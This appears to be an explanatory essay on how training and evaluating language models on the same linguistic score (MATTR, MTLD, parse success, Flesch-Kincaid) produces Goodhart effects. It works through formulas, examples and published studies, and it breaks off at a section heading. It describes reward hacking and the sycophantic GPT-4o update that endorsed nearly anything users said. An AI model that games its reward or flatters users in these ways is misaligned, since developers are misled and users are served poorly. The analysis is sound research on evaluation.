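# Goodhart effects when a language model is trained and judged on the same linguistic score

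## Linguistic scores, fine-tuning and Goodhart's law

A linguistic score is a number that a program computes from the surface of a text. It might measure how varied the vocabulary is, what share of the sentences a parser can analyse, or how easy the text should be to read. People who build language models use such scores because they cost almost nothing, whereas competent readers are slow and expensive. But the builders usually want to know what those readers would think of the text. That is the target quality, and the score is a proxy for it, useful as long as texts that score higher also tend to be better. When a team trains a model to raise a score and then reports the same score as its result, the number can go up while the text gets no better, or gets worse.

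Suppose a team has a model that writes flat, repetitive stories. The team wants richer prose, so it decides to increase vocabulary variety, which it measures by the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR). MATTR is the share of distinct words in a window of fixed length, averaged as the window slides along the text. The team rewards the model for high MATTR, and after some days of training the score on newly written stories rises from, say, 0.80 to 0.88. The team then announces that the model writes richer prose.

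The rise in MATTR shows that the training worked, since the team rewarded varied vocabulary and got it. Whether the prose is also richer depends on whether MATTR still tracks richness in the new model's stories, which nobody has checked. A model can raise its MATTR by using a different verb for "said" in every line of dialogue, and most readers would find that worse. The usual description of these scores makes it easy to mistake a higher score for better prose. For example, *Add-One-In* (2025), on selecting training samples, describes a higher type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) as a "richer vocabulary", which is reasonable as a description of word counts but doesn't show that the prose is richer.

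Two findings suggest how much the claims can differ. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares texts that language models wrote at two sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly they choose each word. MATTR was at least as high at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 for every model in English and Czech, except for DeepSeek in Czech. So the team could probably have gained some of its rise by raising the temperature, without any training. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, uses a related measure of vocabulary variety and finds that models score above the average of the matching human texts in all 72 combinations of model and kind of text. Some of that gap may come from the human messages being short. But it persists for emails, where lengths are similar, with the human corpus scoring 101.5 and the models between 107.3 and 149.8. One model, Mistral Large,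 ranks near the middle on vocabulary variety but still repeatedly opens its texts in the same few ways. If models already score higher than people, too few distinct words may never have been the reason their prose was dull.

### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit and steering by interest rates instead. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relation for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, broke down within a couple of years. His critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime. Banks now competed for deposits,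 and they offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. These round trips swelled the money figures without giving anyone more to spend. The relation for narrow money stayed stable. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

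At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he turned this into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This wording comes from his entry in *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the entry, he calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

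The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating Keith Hoskin's 1996 chapter on accountability, and some writers credit the line to him, including Nathan Lambert in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models from human feedback.

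Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between two quantities and what happens to it when somebody uses one to control the other. Strathern's version is easier to remember, but it considers only whether a single measure is good, and it drops the words "tend to". Goodhart's is more exact for present purposes. After the team's training, MATTR still accurately measures distinct words in a window, but stories with a higher MATTR may no longer please readers more. The words "tend to" also allow for the fact that some regularities survive the pressure.

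A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to its target. British banks and borrowers changed their behaviour because they had an incentive to, but a training procedure has the same effect without anyone cheating or intending it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that training a model means optimising a metric, so in machine learning a measure becomes a target by construction. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, and its argument fits linguistic scores just as well. As developers optimise for a benchmark, its correlation with the underlying capability weakens, and the score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself".

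### How training puts pressure on a score

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example outputs to imitate. In the kinds that matter most here, the model writes its own outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over the outputs it could write for a given prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

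Training adjusts the language model to raise a number called the reward. The reward can be a linguistic score, as with the story-writing team, or a score from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score each output. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of by improving the text.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, DPO can lower the probability of both outputs and still reduce the loss. A linguistic score affects DPO training when it is used to choose the preferred output in each pair.

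Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online method, so the model keeps generating new outputs during training. It generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes outputs that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on a translation system for 1,600 languages, describes GRPO experiments with a reward that averages ChrF++ and BLEU, which both measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

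In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. There is no selection when n = 1, and selection for the score gets stronger as n grows.

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy π from the starting model π₀. For a prompt x, it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over outputs y written by π. It is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as π favours outputs that π₀ would rarely have written. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so that a large departure from π₀ is worthwhile only if it brings a large reward. *Omnilingual MT* describes such a penalty in its final reinforcement-learning set-up. The penalty limits how far the model moves from π₀, whether or not the change is an improvement. Lambert notes that online reinforcement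 learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does.

### Four places where a score can enter

Developers can use a score to filter the training data, keeping only texts that score well, or to reward the model's outputs. They can also use it to choose between training settings, checkpoints (saved states of a model partway through training) or finished outputs, as in best-of-n. And they can report it as the result.

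The same score can be used to filter data, reward the model, choose training settings and report results. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the grammar of language models in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. For Danish, they kept only Wikipedia sentences that one parser scored above a threshold, and used their opening words as prompts. The model continued each prompt eight times, and a reward combining the parser's analysis with MATTR selected a preferred and a rejected continuation for DPO. They chose the training settings and the number of rounds by the same parser's score on held-out prompts. The main Danish result, also measured with this parser, was that the share of continuations with at least one valid sentence rose from 69% to 96.9%. The researchers knew that this figure was not enough evidence on its own, so they also used a second parser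 and native speakers.

Choosing settings and checkpoints is the easiest of these uses to overlook. The second parser never served as a reward in any of the three languages, but Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues acknowledge that it helped to decide the settings and when to stop training for Icelandic. Its Icelandic scores are therefore a little less independent than they look. Any team that tests ten checkpoints and reports the highest score has the same problem, because part of the best checkpoint's lead is luck.

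How much the reported number is worth depends on what happened at the other three places. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) offers a convenient notation, in which a measure M is the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy ξ. For two versions of a model this gives

ΔM = ΔG + Δξ

where ΔM is the change in the score, ΔG the change in target quality and Δξ the change in everything else that moves the score. A results table contains only ΔM. If the score played no part in making either version, there is often no particular reason for ξ to differ much between them, and a higher score is decent evidence of better text. (Often, because a changed sampling temperature would do it.) Filtering, rewarding and choosing by the score all select for a high M, and a high ξ serves for that as well as a high G. The team's gain of 0.08 could be all improvement or all discrepancy.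 It could also be a large rise in ξ that hides a fall in G. The MATTR figure is the same in each case.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in machine translation and calls it metric interference. An ordinary evaluation computes M(x, h(x), r) from a source text x, the model's translation h(x) and a reference r. If the metric has also helped shape the translation, the evaluation computes M(x, h(x; M), r), so the score depends on the metric twice. Interference did more damage when a metric chose among finished translations than when it only filtered the training data. After filtering, most other metrics still showed an improvement over randomly chosen data. A score that has already been used in this way can therefore still be informative to the extent that it still tracks quality, but measuring that extent requires evidence other than the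 score itself.

### Over-optimisation and overfitting

A standard remedy is to keep some prompts out of training and measure the score on those. This is a good safeguard against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning anything general, and so does badly on new ones. *Omnilingual MT* mentions a similar failure. When the instruction data followed a few narrow templates, training raised the scores on similar data, but the gains did not carry over to other material.

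Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the target quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the word more broadly, to include optimisation that has merely stopped helping. Typically the text gets better for a while and then worse, while the proxy rises throughout. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting by what the numbers measure. When a model overfits, its training and test results diverge, although both measure the same task. An over-optimised model has improved at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. If the story-writing model has learned to vary its verbs absurdly, it will do so for prompts it has never seen, and its held-out MATTR will be high.

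The Icelandic experiments in *SAGA* include a case of this kind. An online variant of DPO, used as a comparison method, raised the success rate on held-out prompts from 70.4% to 82.7% under the training parser but lowered it from 75.8% to 71.8% under a second parser. Overfitting to the training prompts cannot explain this, since both parsers were applied to continuations of prompts the model had not trained on. A team with only the training parser would have reported a gain of twelve points, even with a properly held-out test set. The second parser was trained on historical Icelandic and is imperfect on modern text, so the drop is evidence of worse grammar but not proof.

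The same thing can happen with human approval as the proxy. Lambert gives an example in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o after adding a reward that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version endorsed nearly anything a user said. It had done well on offline benchmarks, and users had preferred it in live comparisons. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update three days after release. More conversations from more users would probably have produced the same favourable result, because training had raised the same user approval that the live comparisons measured.

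## How scores for vocabulary and grammar are computed, and what they miss

The formulas behind most linguistic scores are short, and working through them by hand shows which texts they favour. Vocabulary scores start from two counts. The tokens of a text are its running words, repeats included, and the types are the distinct words among them. The type-token ratio (TTR) divides the second count by the first:

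TTR = V / N

where V is the number of types and N the number of tokens. "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat by the door" has 13 tokens. Four of them are "the" and two are "sat", so there are only 9 types, and the TTR is 9/13, or 0.69. The string "lamp river seven quickly under Tuesday soap argue green because violin nine melt" also has 13 tokens, all different, so its TTR is 1.0. English prose can't go on for long without repeating words like "the" and "of", so the top of the scale belongs to lists of unconnected words.

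A high type-token ratio (TTR) may still be a sign of good writing. *Comparative Computational Analysis of Global Structure in Canonical, Non-Canonical and Non-Literary Texts* (2020) describes a rich vocabulary as a common hallmark of good authorship. It cites Simonton's 1990 claim that lexical diversity goes with aesthetic success in Shakespeare's sonnets. But Shakespeare wasn't writing to raise his TTR, so a correlation among his sonnets doesn't show what a model will write when it is rewarded for a high one. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) also concedes that the line between diversity, richness, sophistication and density is not fully clear, and TTR measures only how seldom words recur.

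### Text length and the type-token ratio

Covington Innovations, the website of the linguist Michael Covington, calls TTR "a badly conceived statistic" because it depends on text length. A 2,000-word text doesn't have twice the vocabulary of a 1,000-word text, since the writer has already used the common words and each new page adds fewer new ones.

Heaps' law describes this slowdown. It states that vocabulary grows roughly as V = αN^β, where α and β are constants for a given body of text and β is less than 1. Dividing by N gives

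TTR = αN^(β−1)

which falls as N grows, since the exponent is negative. If β were 0.5, a text four times as long would have half the TTR. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives this relation for long texts and finds that it fits very large corpora closely. The effect is also easy to see in a single book. Walt Whitman kept adding poems to *Leaves of Grass*, and *A Computational Approach to Walt Whitman's Stylistic Changes in Leaves of Grass* (2021) calculates that its TTR fell from 0.185 in the 1855 edition to 0.106 in that of 1891–92. Nobody should conclude that Whitman's vocabulary had shrunk.

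A language model can therefore raise its TTR most easily by writing less. A developer could raise the score by deleting the second half of every output, and a fine-tuned model that has only become terser will appear to have a richer vocabulary.

TTR also depends on what counts as the same word. The Whitman study first reduces words to their dictionary forms, or lemmas, so that "come", "came" and "coming" are one type. Without that step, languages with many inflected forms get higher ratios, and *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022) uses TTR to measure how complex a language's word forms are. TTRs for Icelandic and English are therefore not comparable as measures of style. The scale also varies between papers, and *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) multiplies the ratio by 100.

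### Moving windows and MTLD

The obvious remedy for the length problem is to compute TTR on pieces of equal length. One older method cuts the text into successive segments and averages their ratios, but a text of 120 words cut into segments of 50 leaves an awkward 20 words over. MATTR, which Covington and Joe McFall published in 2010, instead moves its window along the text one word at a time:

MATTR = (1 / (N − w + 1)) × Σ (Vᵢ / w)

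Here w is the window length and Vᵢ is the number of types in the window that starts at token i. The sum runs over all N − w + 1 positions. *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) describes the result as independent of text length, and *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025) reports that several recent studies strongly recommend it for this reason.

In the sentence about the cat and the dog, a window of five words has nine positions. Five of these windows contain five distinct words, and the other four contain four because "the" occurs twice in them. MATTR is therefore 41/45, or 0.91. With a window of ten words it is 0.75, so a MATTR means little unless its window is known. The text-analysis package koRpus uses 100 words by default, according to its *MATTR* documentation, while the Alzheimer's study used ten in one version and moved the window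 five words at a time.

MATTR also ignores any repeat that comes w or more tokens after the last use of the word, where w is the window length. If a text repeats the same 20 different words in the same order forever, any 20 consecutive tokens contain each word exactly once, so a window of 20 gives a MATTR of 1.0 even though the whole-text TTR falls towards zero. With a window of 50, MATTR drops to 0.4 because no window contains more than 20 types, but a loop of 50 different words again scores 1.0. A model can therefore score well by spacing out the words it repeats, and a story can tell the same anecdote on every page without lowering its score.

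The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) lets the length of the piece vary instead. A program reads the text word by word and keeps a running TTR. When the ratio drops below a threshold, the program notes how many words it has read, resets the count and starts again at the next word. MTLD is the average length of these spans:

MTLD = (1/m) × Σ nⱼ

where m is the number of spans and nⱼ the length of span j. The usual threshold is 0.72, from Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis's validation study of 2010. In the example sentence, the running TTR first falls below 0.72 at the second "sat", the tenth word, where it is 7/10. MTLD is a number of words, then, and has no upper limit of 1.

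MTLD handles the endless loop of 20 words much better. The running ratio falls below 0.72 at the 28th word, so MTLD is 28, which is low. But if the text cycles through 100 different words, each span lasts 139 words, so MTLD is 139. That is higher than the 94.6 that *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) measured on 2,000 human texts from eleven domains.

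Dubois and colleagues also show how high MTLD goes when a text stops making sense. They had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, continue the same prompts at different sampling temperatures. MTLD was 28.2 at temperature 0.5 and 121.4 at temperature 1. At 1.3 it reached 15,265, and the output was often nonsense. The texts at that setting averaged only 443 tokens, so no single one can contain a span of 15,265 words, and the program must have either run texts together or extrapolated from unfinished spans. Even so, the score clearly rises with temperature, because a model that picks words almost at random seldom repeats itself. Dubois and colleagues treat the human figure as the standard and count an excess as a departure from it, which is more sensible than treating a higher MTLD as better.

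Short texts cause a separate problem, because they contain few complete spans. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of learners' speech in which MTLD depended less on length than TTR did in texts of at least 100 tokens. The paper sets its own minimum at 30 tokens, because some of its texts for beginners have fewer than 100. Many chatbot replies would also have fewer than 100.

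### Variety within one text and across many

TTR, MATTR and MTLD measure repetition within a text. A developer may care more about variety across texts, such as whether a model tells a different story each time someone asks for one. If a model answers every request with the same sentence about the cat and the dog, each answer has a TTR of 0.69, even though the answers don't vary at all. The stock openings that *SlopBench* found in Mistral Large's texts are a milder case, since a phrase that occurs once in each of a thousand texts isn't repeated within any of them.

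Distinct-n and self-BLEU are common scores for variety across texts. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "the cat" is a 2-gram. Distinct-n pools the outputs and computes

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams

For a single text, distinct-1 equals the TTR. The example sentence has twelve 2-grams, all different, so its distinct-2 is 1.0, although its TTR is 0.69. If the model writes the sentence ten times, the pool has 130 tokens but still only 9 types, and distinct-1 drops to 0.07. Distinct-n has the same length problem as TTR, because a larger pool contains more repeats. A fair comparison needs the same number of outputs at similar lengths.

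Self-BLEU reuses the translation score BLEU, which takes the share of the output's 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams that also occur in a reference, combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the result if the output is too short. For self-BLEU, each of k outputs takes a turn as the text under test, with all the others as its references:

self-BLEU = (1/k) × Σ BLEU(yᵢ, all yⱼ with j ≠ i)

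A low self-BLEU means that the outputs share few phrases and so are more varied. Ten copies of one sentence have a self-BLEU of 1.

Self-BLEU has a second meaning, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in a footnote to *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Some researchers use the name for BLEU computed between a system's input and its output. *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering* (2021) reports a mean of 75.66 out of 100 in this sense, and treats it as a success because the simplified sentences keep most of the original wording. In the first sense, the same score would be a sign that the system's outputs are too much alike.

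Both scores compare only wording, so two stories with the same plot count as different if they are told in different words. A model can also improve its scores by putting an irrelevant name or number in each output, or by making spelling mistakes, since every misspelt word creates n-grams that occur nowhere else. Ito and colleagues warn that greater diversity may reduce clarity, and advise researchers always to use diversity scores alongside other criteria. This advice matters even more when a diversity score serves as a reward.

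Pooling texts doesn't always turn a within-text score into an across-text one. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) is about language models that play patients with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. It computes MTLD for each patient's side of a conversation, then for all conversations joined end to end. The joined figure was considerably lower than the single-conversation average for human patients, but about the same for simulated ones. *PSI-Bench* suggests that human patients may share vocabulary with one another while simulated ones do not. This is doubtful because MTLD resets its count after every span. A word that two patients share lowers the score only if both use it in the same span, and spans are short compared with a whole corpus. The drop may have more to do with how the two averages weigh long and repetitive conversations. Distinct-n or self-BLEU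 would have tested for shared vocabulary more directly.

### Scores for grammar

Grammar scores depend on a parser, a program that assigns a grammatical structure to a sentence. The simplest score is parse success, the fraction of sentences the parser can analyse. A rule-based parser fails on any sentence its rules don't cover, so a failure can mean either that the sentence is ungrammatical or that the rules are incomplete. Many statistical parsers produce some structure for any string of words, so a developer has to define success by setting a threshold on the parser's own score.

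A model can raise its parse success by writing simpler sentences. If it replaces a long sentence that the parser can't handle with "It was a good day", the score goes up but the information is lost. Splitting sentences also raises the score. A sentence can parse completely without making sense, as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" does. A developer might add a vocabulary score such as MATTR to the reward to discourage a model from repeating one easily parsed sentence, as Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues did, but the model could still write many different ones.

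Other scores measure how complex the structure is. In a dependency analysis, every word except one depends on another word, its head, and the remaining word is the root, usually the main verb. In "The cat sat", "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sat". Dependency distance is the number of positions between a word and its head, averaged over the words of a sentence or text:

mean dependency distance = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ |i − h(i)|

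where n is the number of words in the sentence, i the position of a word and h(i) the position of its head, with the root left out. Dependency depth is the number of steps from the root to the word furthest down the tree, which is 2 in "The cat sat".

Depth and dependency distance are both easy to inflate. "She knew that the cat sat" has a depth of 3, "You said that she knew that the cat sat" has a depth of 4, and each further clause of this kind adds a level. Moving a phrase is enough to raise dependency distance. In "The cat sat on the mat by the door", the subject is next to its verb. Reordering the same nine words as "The cat on the mat by the door sat" puts the verb seven positions after the subject and makes the sentence worse.

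It isn't obvious whether more or less syntactic complexity would improve a model's writing. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, found five that reported a difference in syntactic complexity between AI and human writing. Four found the AI text more complex, and the fifth gave no direction. So a developer who rewards complexity may be increasing what models already have in excess, as with vocabulary.

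Grammatical diversity measures how much sentence structure varies. One method labels each word with its part of speech (noun, verb, determiner and so on) and applies distinct-n to the labels. The example sentence scores lower on its labels than on its words, because "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat by the door" have the same sequence of labels: determiner, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun. All eleven three-word sequences in the full sentence are different, but the eleven corresponding label sequences include only seven distinct ones. TTR doesn't detect this repetition. One study in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey found that language models repeat longer part-of-speech sequences more often than people do.

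Another method compares whole parse trees. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of changes (adding, removing or relabelling a node) that turns one into the other. The diversity of a set of sentences is the average distance over all pairs. Longer sentences have larger trees and so tend to be further apart, unless the researcher divides the distance by tree size.

Inserting "however" or "quietly" at a different point in each sentence raises the label-based score, and adding a pointless parenthesis to every other sentence raises the tree-based score. Garbled text can also score well on both, because the tagger and parser still produce labels and trees for it, and unusual word order gives unusual structures. MTLD has the same problem with text sampled at high temperatures, but here the parser's mistakes also add to the apparent diversity.

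### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

Readability scores are older than any of these. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached in order to understand a text:

FKGL = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula uses only average sentence length and average syllables per word. A lower grade should mean an easier text. Rudolf Flesch built the formula's predecessors in the 1940s from reading tests for children in grades 3 to 7. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues set the present weights in 1975, after testing 531 people at US Navy training schools on 18 passages from training manuals. People wrote all the passages, so it was reasonable to assume that a full stop marked the end of a sentence.

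Every word in the example sentence has one syllable, so its grade is 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about 1.3. Adding a misplaced full stop, as in "The cat sat on the. Mat and the dog sat by the door.", halves the average sentence length and lowers the grade to about −1.3, so the broken version scores as more than two school years easier to read.

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, tried such edits on the output of five systems that simplify news sentences. They inserted either full stops or "the" at random, replaced random words with a full stop or with "the", replaced the longest word with "the", and combined the random full stop with the longest-word replacement. They applied each edit to between 10% and 100% of the sentences and averaged over 100 runs. They also computed BLEU and SARI, a simplification score that compares the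 words a system added, kept and deleted with those in human simplifications.

The table gives the results for one of the systems, Dress-Ls, when every sentence was edited.

| Edit | Grade level (lower is "easier") | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
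| Full stop and longest-word replacement together | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Inserting "the" was meant to lower the average number of syllables per word, but it also lengthens the sentences, and the two effects nearly cancel. Adding full stops lowers the grade far more. With the combined edit, the grade of another system, Hybrid, fell to −0.07.

Editing fewer sentences is more worrying, because the changes would be hard to notice. Before any edits, Dress-Ls had the best BLEU and SARI scores, but Hybrid had the better grade level, at 4.78. Adding full stops at random to only a tenth of Dress-Ls's sentences lowered its grade level to 4.54, while its BLEU fell slightly to 0.233 and its SARI hardly changed. It would then have led on all three measures. Tanprasert and Kauchak point out that a system can have the same bias by accident, for example if it tends to split sentences. Training with this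 formula in the reward would favour any such habit.

The SARI column also shows the risk of relying on a second automatic score without checking what it responds to. No edit changed SARI by more than 0.004, partly because "the" is so common that an inserted one often matches a word in the human version, which offsets losses elsewhere. BLEU fell by more than a quarter in the worst case, but that is a modest drop for text in which every sentence has a full stop in the middle and "the" in place of its longest word.

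Researchers had often taken the formula's scores at face value. The 2021 simplification paper that reported self-BLEU also found that its system lowered the grade level by 5.43 on average, and concluded that the new sentences had "much higher readability". The sentences may have been more readable, but adding enough stray full stops would have lowered the score by the same amount. Tanprasert and Kauchak add that nobody has shown that the score affects comprehension.

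*Keep it Simple* (2021) used one readability formula in training and a different measure, Lexile, only in evaluation. This was partly accidental, since Lexile's code isn't public and the researchers had to enter texts by hand on its website. Reporting Lexile as well was still better than reporting only the score used in training.

Tanprasert and Kauchak would rather have researchers report the parts of the formula separately, along with the share of sentences that a system splits, to show how the system changed the text. Hybrid cut the average sentence from 23.1 words to 12.4, close to the 12.7 of the human simplifications, but it never split a sentence, so it must have done this by deleting words. A single grade level doesn't show that. The separate figures wouldn't be safe as rewards either, but they make it harder to mistake deletion for simplification.

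### More diverse than people

When a diversity score is used as a measure of good writing, it helps to know how good, or at least ordinary, human writing scores. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 ChatGPT essays, 30 from each of four models, with 240 human ones. All the essays responded to the same question from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, about whether broad knowledge is better than specialising in one subject. The human writers were paid participants from an online pool. Half were native English speakers, and both the native and non-native groups were split equally by highest qualification into high school, bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels.

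Jarvis, who validated MTLD with McCarthy, has long argued that scores like TTR capture only one part of what readers perceive as diversity. The study therefore measured six dimensions:

- volume, the number of words
- abundance, the number of different lemmas
- variety-repetition, measured by MATTR with a window of 50 words
- evenness, or how equally the text spreads its words over the lemmas
- disparity, which depends on how many words in the text share a meaning
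- dispersion, the relative number of times a word recurs within 20 words, so that a lower figure means more diversity

The ChatGPT essays were significantly more diverse than the human essays on all six measures. Mean MATTR was 42.99 for the models and 38.49 for the people. A ratio can't exceed 1, but these figures make sense as the number of different lemmas per 50 words, which gives ratios of 0.86 and 0.77. They can't be percentages, because the human ratio would then be only 0.38. The average human essay had 131 different lemmas in 273 words, a ratio of 0.48, and a 50-word window should give a higher ratio than the whole text.

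| Writer | Words | Lemmas | MATTR as reported | MATTR as a ratio | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 38.49 | 0.77 | 16.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.28 | 0.83 | 8.65 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.52 | 0.83 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.18 | 0.88 | 5.81 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 44.97 | 0.90 | 4.81 |

The two newest models, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, were the furthest from the human values on MATTR and dispersion. Their average MATTR scores were higher than 43.53, the score of the most varied of the 240 human essays. Length doesn't explain this, since GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest of the ChatGPT essays. Kendro and colleagues trained a classifier on the four dimensions that don't depend on length, and it correctly identified 70 of 72 held-out essays as human or machine.

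The same scores did not distinguish the human writers by education or native language. Native speakers with doctorates and second-language writers with a high-school education had almost the same MATTR, and the classifier predicted both traits no better than chance. The question may have been too easy to bring out differences, and a flat fee gave people little reason to take their time. Still, a sensitive measure of writing ability would probably have shown some difference between these groups.

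The study supports the narrow conclusion that more lexical diversity is not the same as more human-like diversity. For these models on this question, training for a higher MATTR would have widened the gap with human writers. If the story-writing team in the earlier example had used the same window and counted lemmas, its rise from 0.80 to 0.88 would have taken its model from slightly above the human average to the level of GPT-4.5. Nobody in the study rated the essays' quality, so it doesn't show whether the more diverse ones were better or worse.

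In Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey of 44 older studies, nearly all of those that compared lexical diversity found AI text less diverse than human text, and only two found it more diverse. But 25 of the 44 used GPT-3.5. One study that tested two generations of models found GPT-3.5 less diverse than the human writers and GPT-4 more diverse, which suggests that the usual complaint about AI's poor vocabulary is partly out of date. Model age can't explain everything, though, because Kendro and colleagues found even GPT-3.5 more diverse than their human writers. Genre, prompt, the choice of human writers and the handling of length probably matter too. A developer should measure a model against suitable human texts before trying to raise its lexical diversity.

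*PSI-Bench* evaluates how realistic simulated patients are, and it includes expert judgments of the texts. Human patients had lower MTLD scores than nearly all the simulated ones, and they differed much more from one another. Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their majority choice agreed with the benchmark's ranking in 92% of cases. That ranking also reflects message length, emotional development and other features, so the agreement doesn't show how well the vocabulary score works on its own. But in their comments, the professionals described the less realistic conversations as overly polished, often with sophisticated vocabulary and little hesitation, and found simpler, more fragmented language more convincing.

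## Why selecting text by a score weakens its link to quality

Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted their stray full stops on purpose, but a developer can exploit a flaw in a score without looking for it. If some of a model's outputs score well because of the flaw, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring outputs will tend to keep those. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a score can break its link to quality: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

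### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The regressional effect comes from noise. If a developer keeps the stories with the highest MATTR, a story about a street market may outscore an equally good one about a chess game because a market gives the writer more things to name. A story selected this way is probably good, but it probably also had a helpful subject, so its quality will usually be less impressive than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes it as the easiest of the four effects to deal with, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score.

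In the extremal effect, selection pushes the score beyond the range in which it tracked quality. Among ordinary essays, a more varied vocabulary may well go with better writing. The texts that Dubois and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.3 had a far higher MTLD than ordinary essays and were often nonsense. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to limited data, such as a straight line to a curved relation. Or the relation may change, as when a parser that works well on edited prose is run on strings that no person would write. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating from data instead of interpolating, and warns that the change can be sharp and hard to anticipate.

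The causal effect occurs when someone raises the score without changing what linked it to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but a model rewarded for length can write longer answers that are no more informative. In the most direct version, someone changes only the measurement, which is roughly what happens when a stray full stop alters a text's readability grade.

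Manheim and Garrabrant apply the term "causal effect" only to interventions. Under their definition, reinforcement learning can produce the effect because it changes how the model writes, but best-of-n sampling can't because the developer only chooses among texts the model has already written. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a looser definition and treats the causal effect as a generalisation of the regressional one.

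The adversarial effect involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose a company collects training text from the web and keeps only pages with high lexical diversity. Site owners who want their pages included could pad them with rare words. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this effect a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the scheme, Manheim concedes that the adversarial kind is less clear than the others and needs more work. The other three effects can occur even if the language model has no goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its 2022 models as too weak for adversarial strategies and says its results might not hold for more capable ones.

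### The best of 100 outputs

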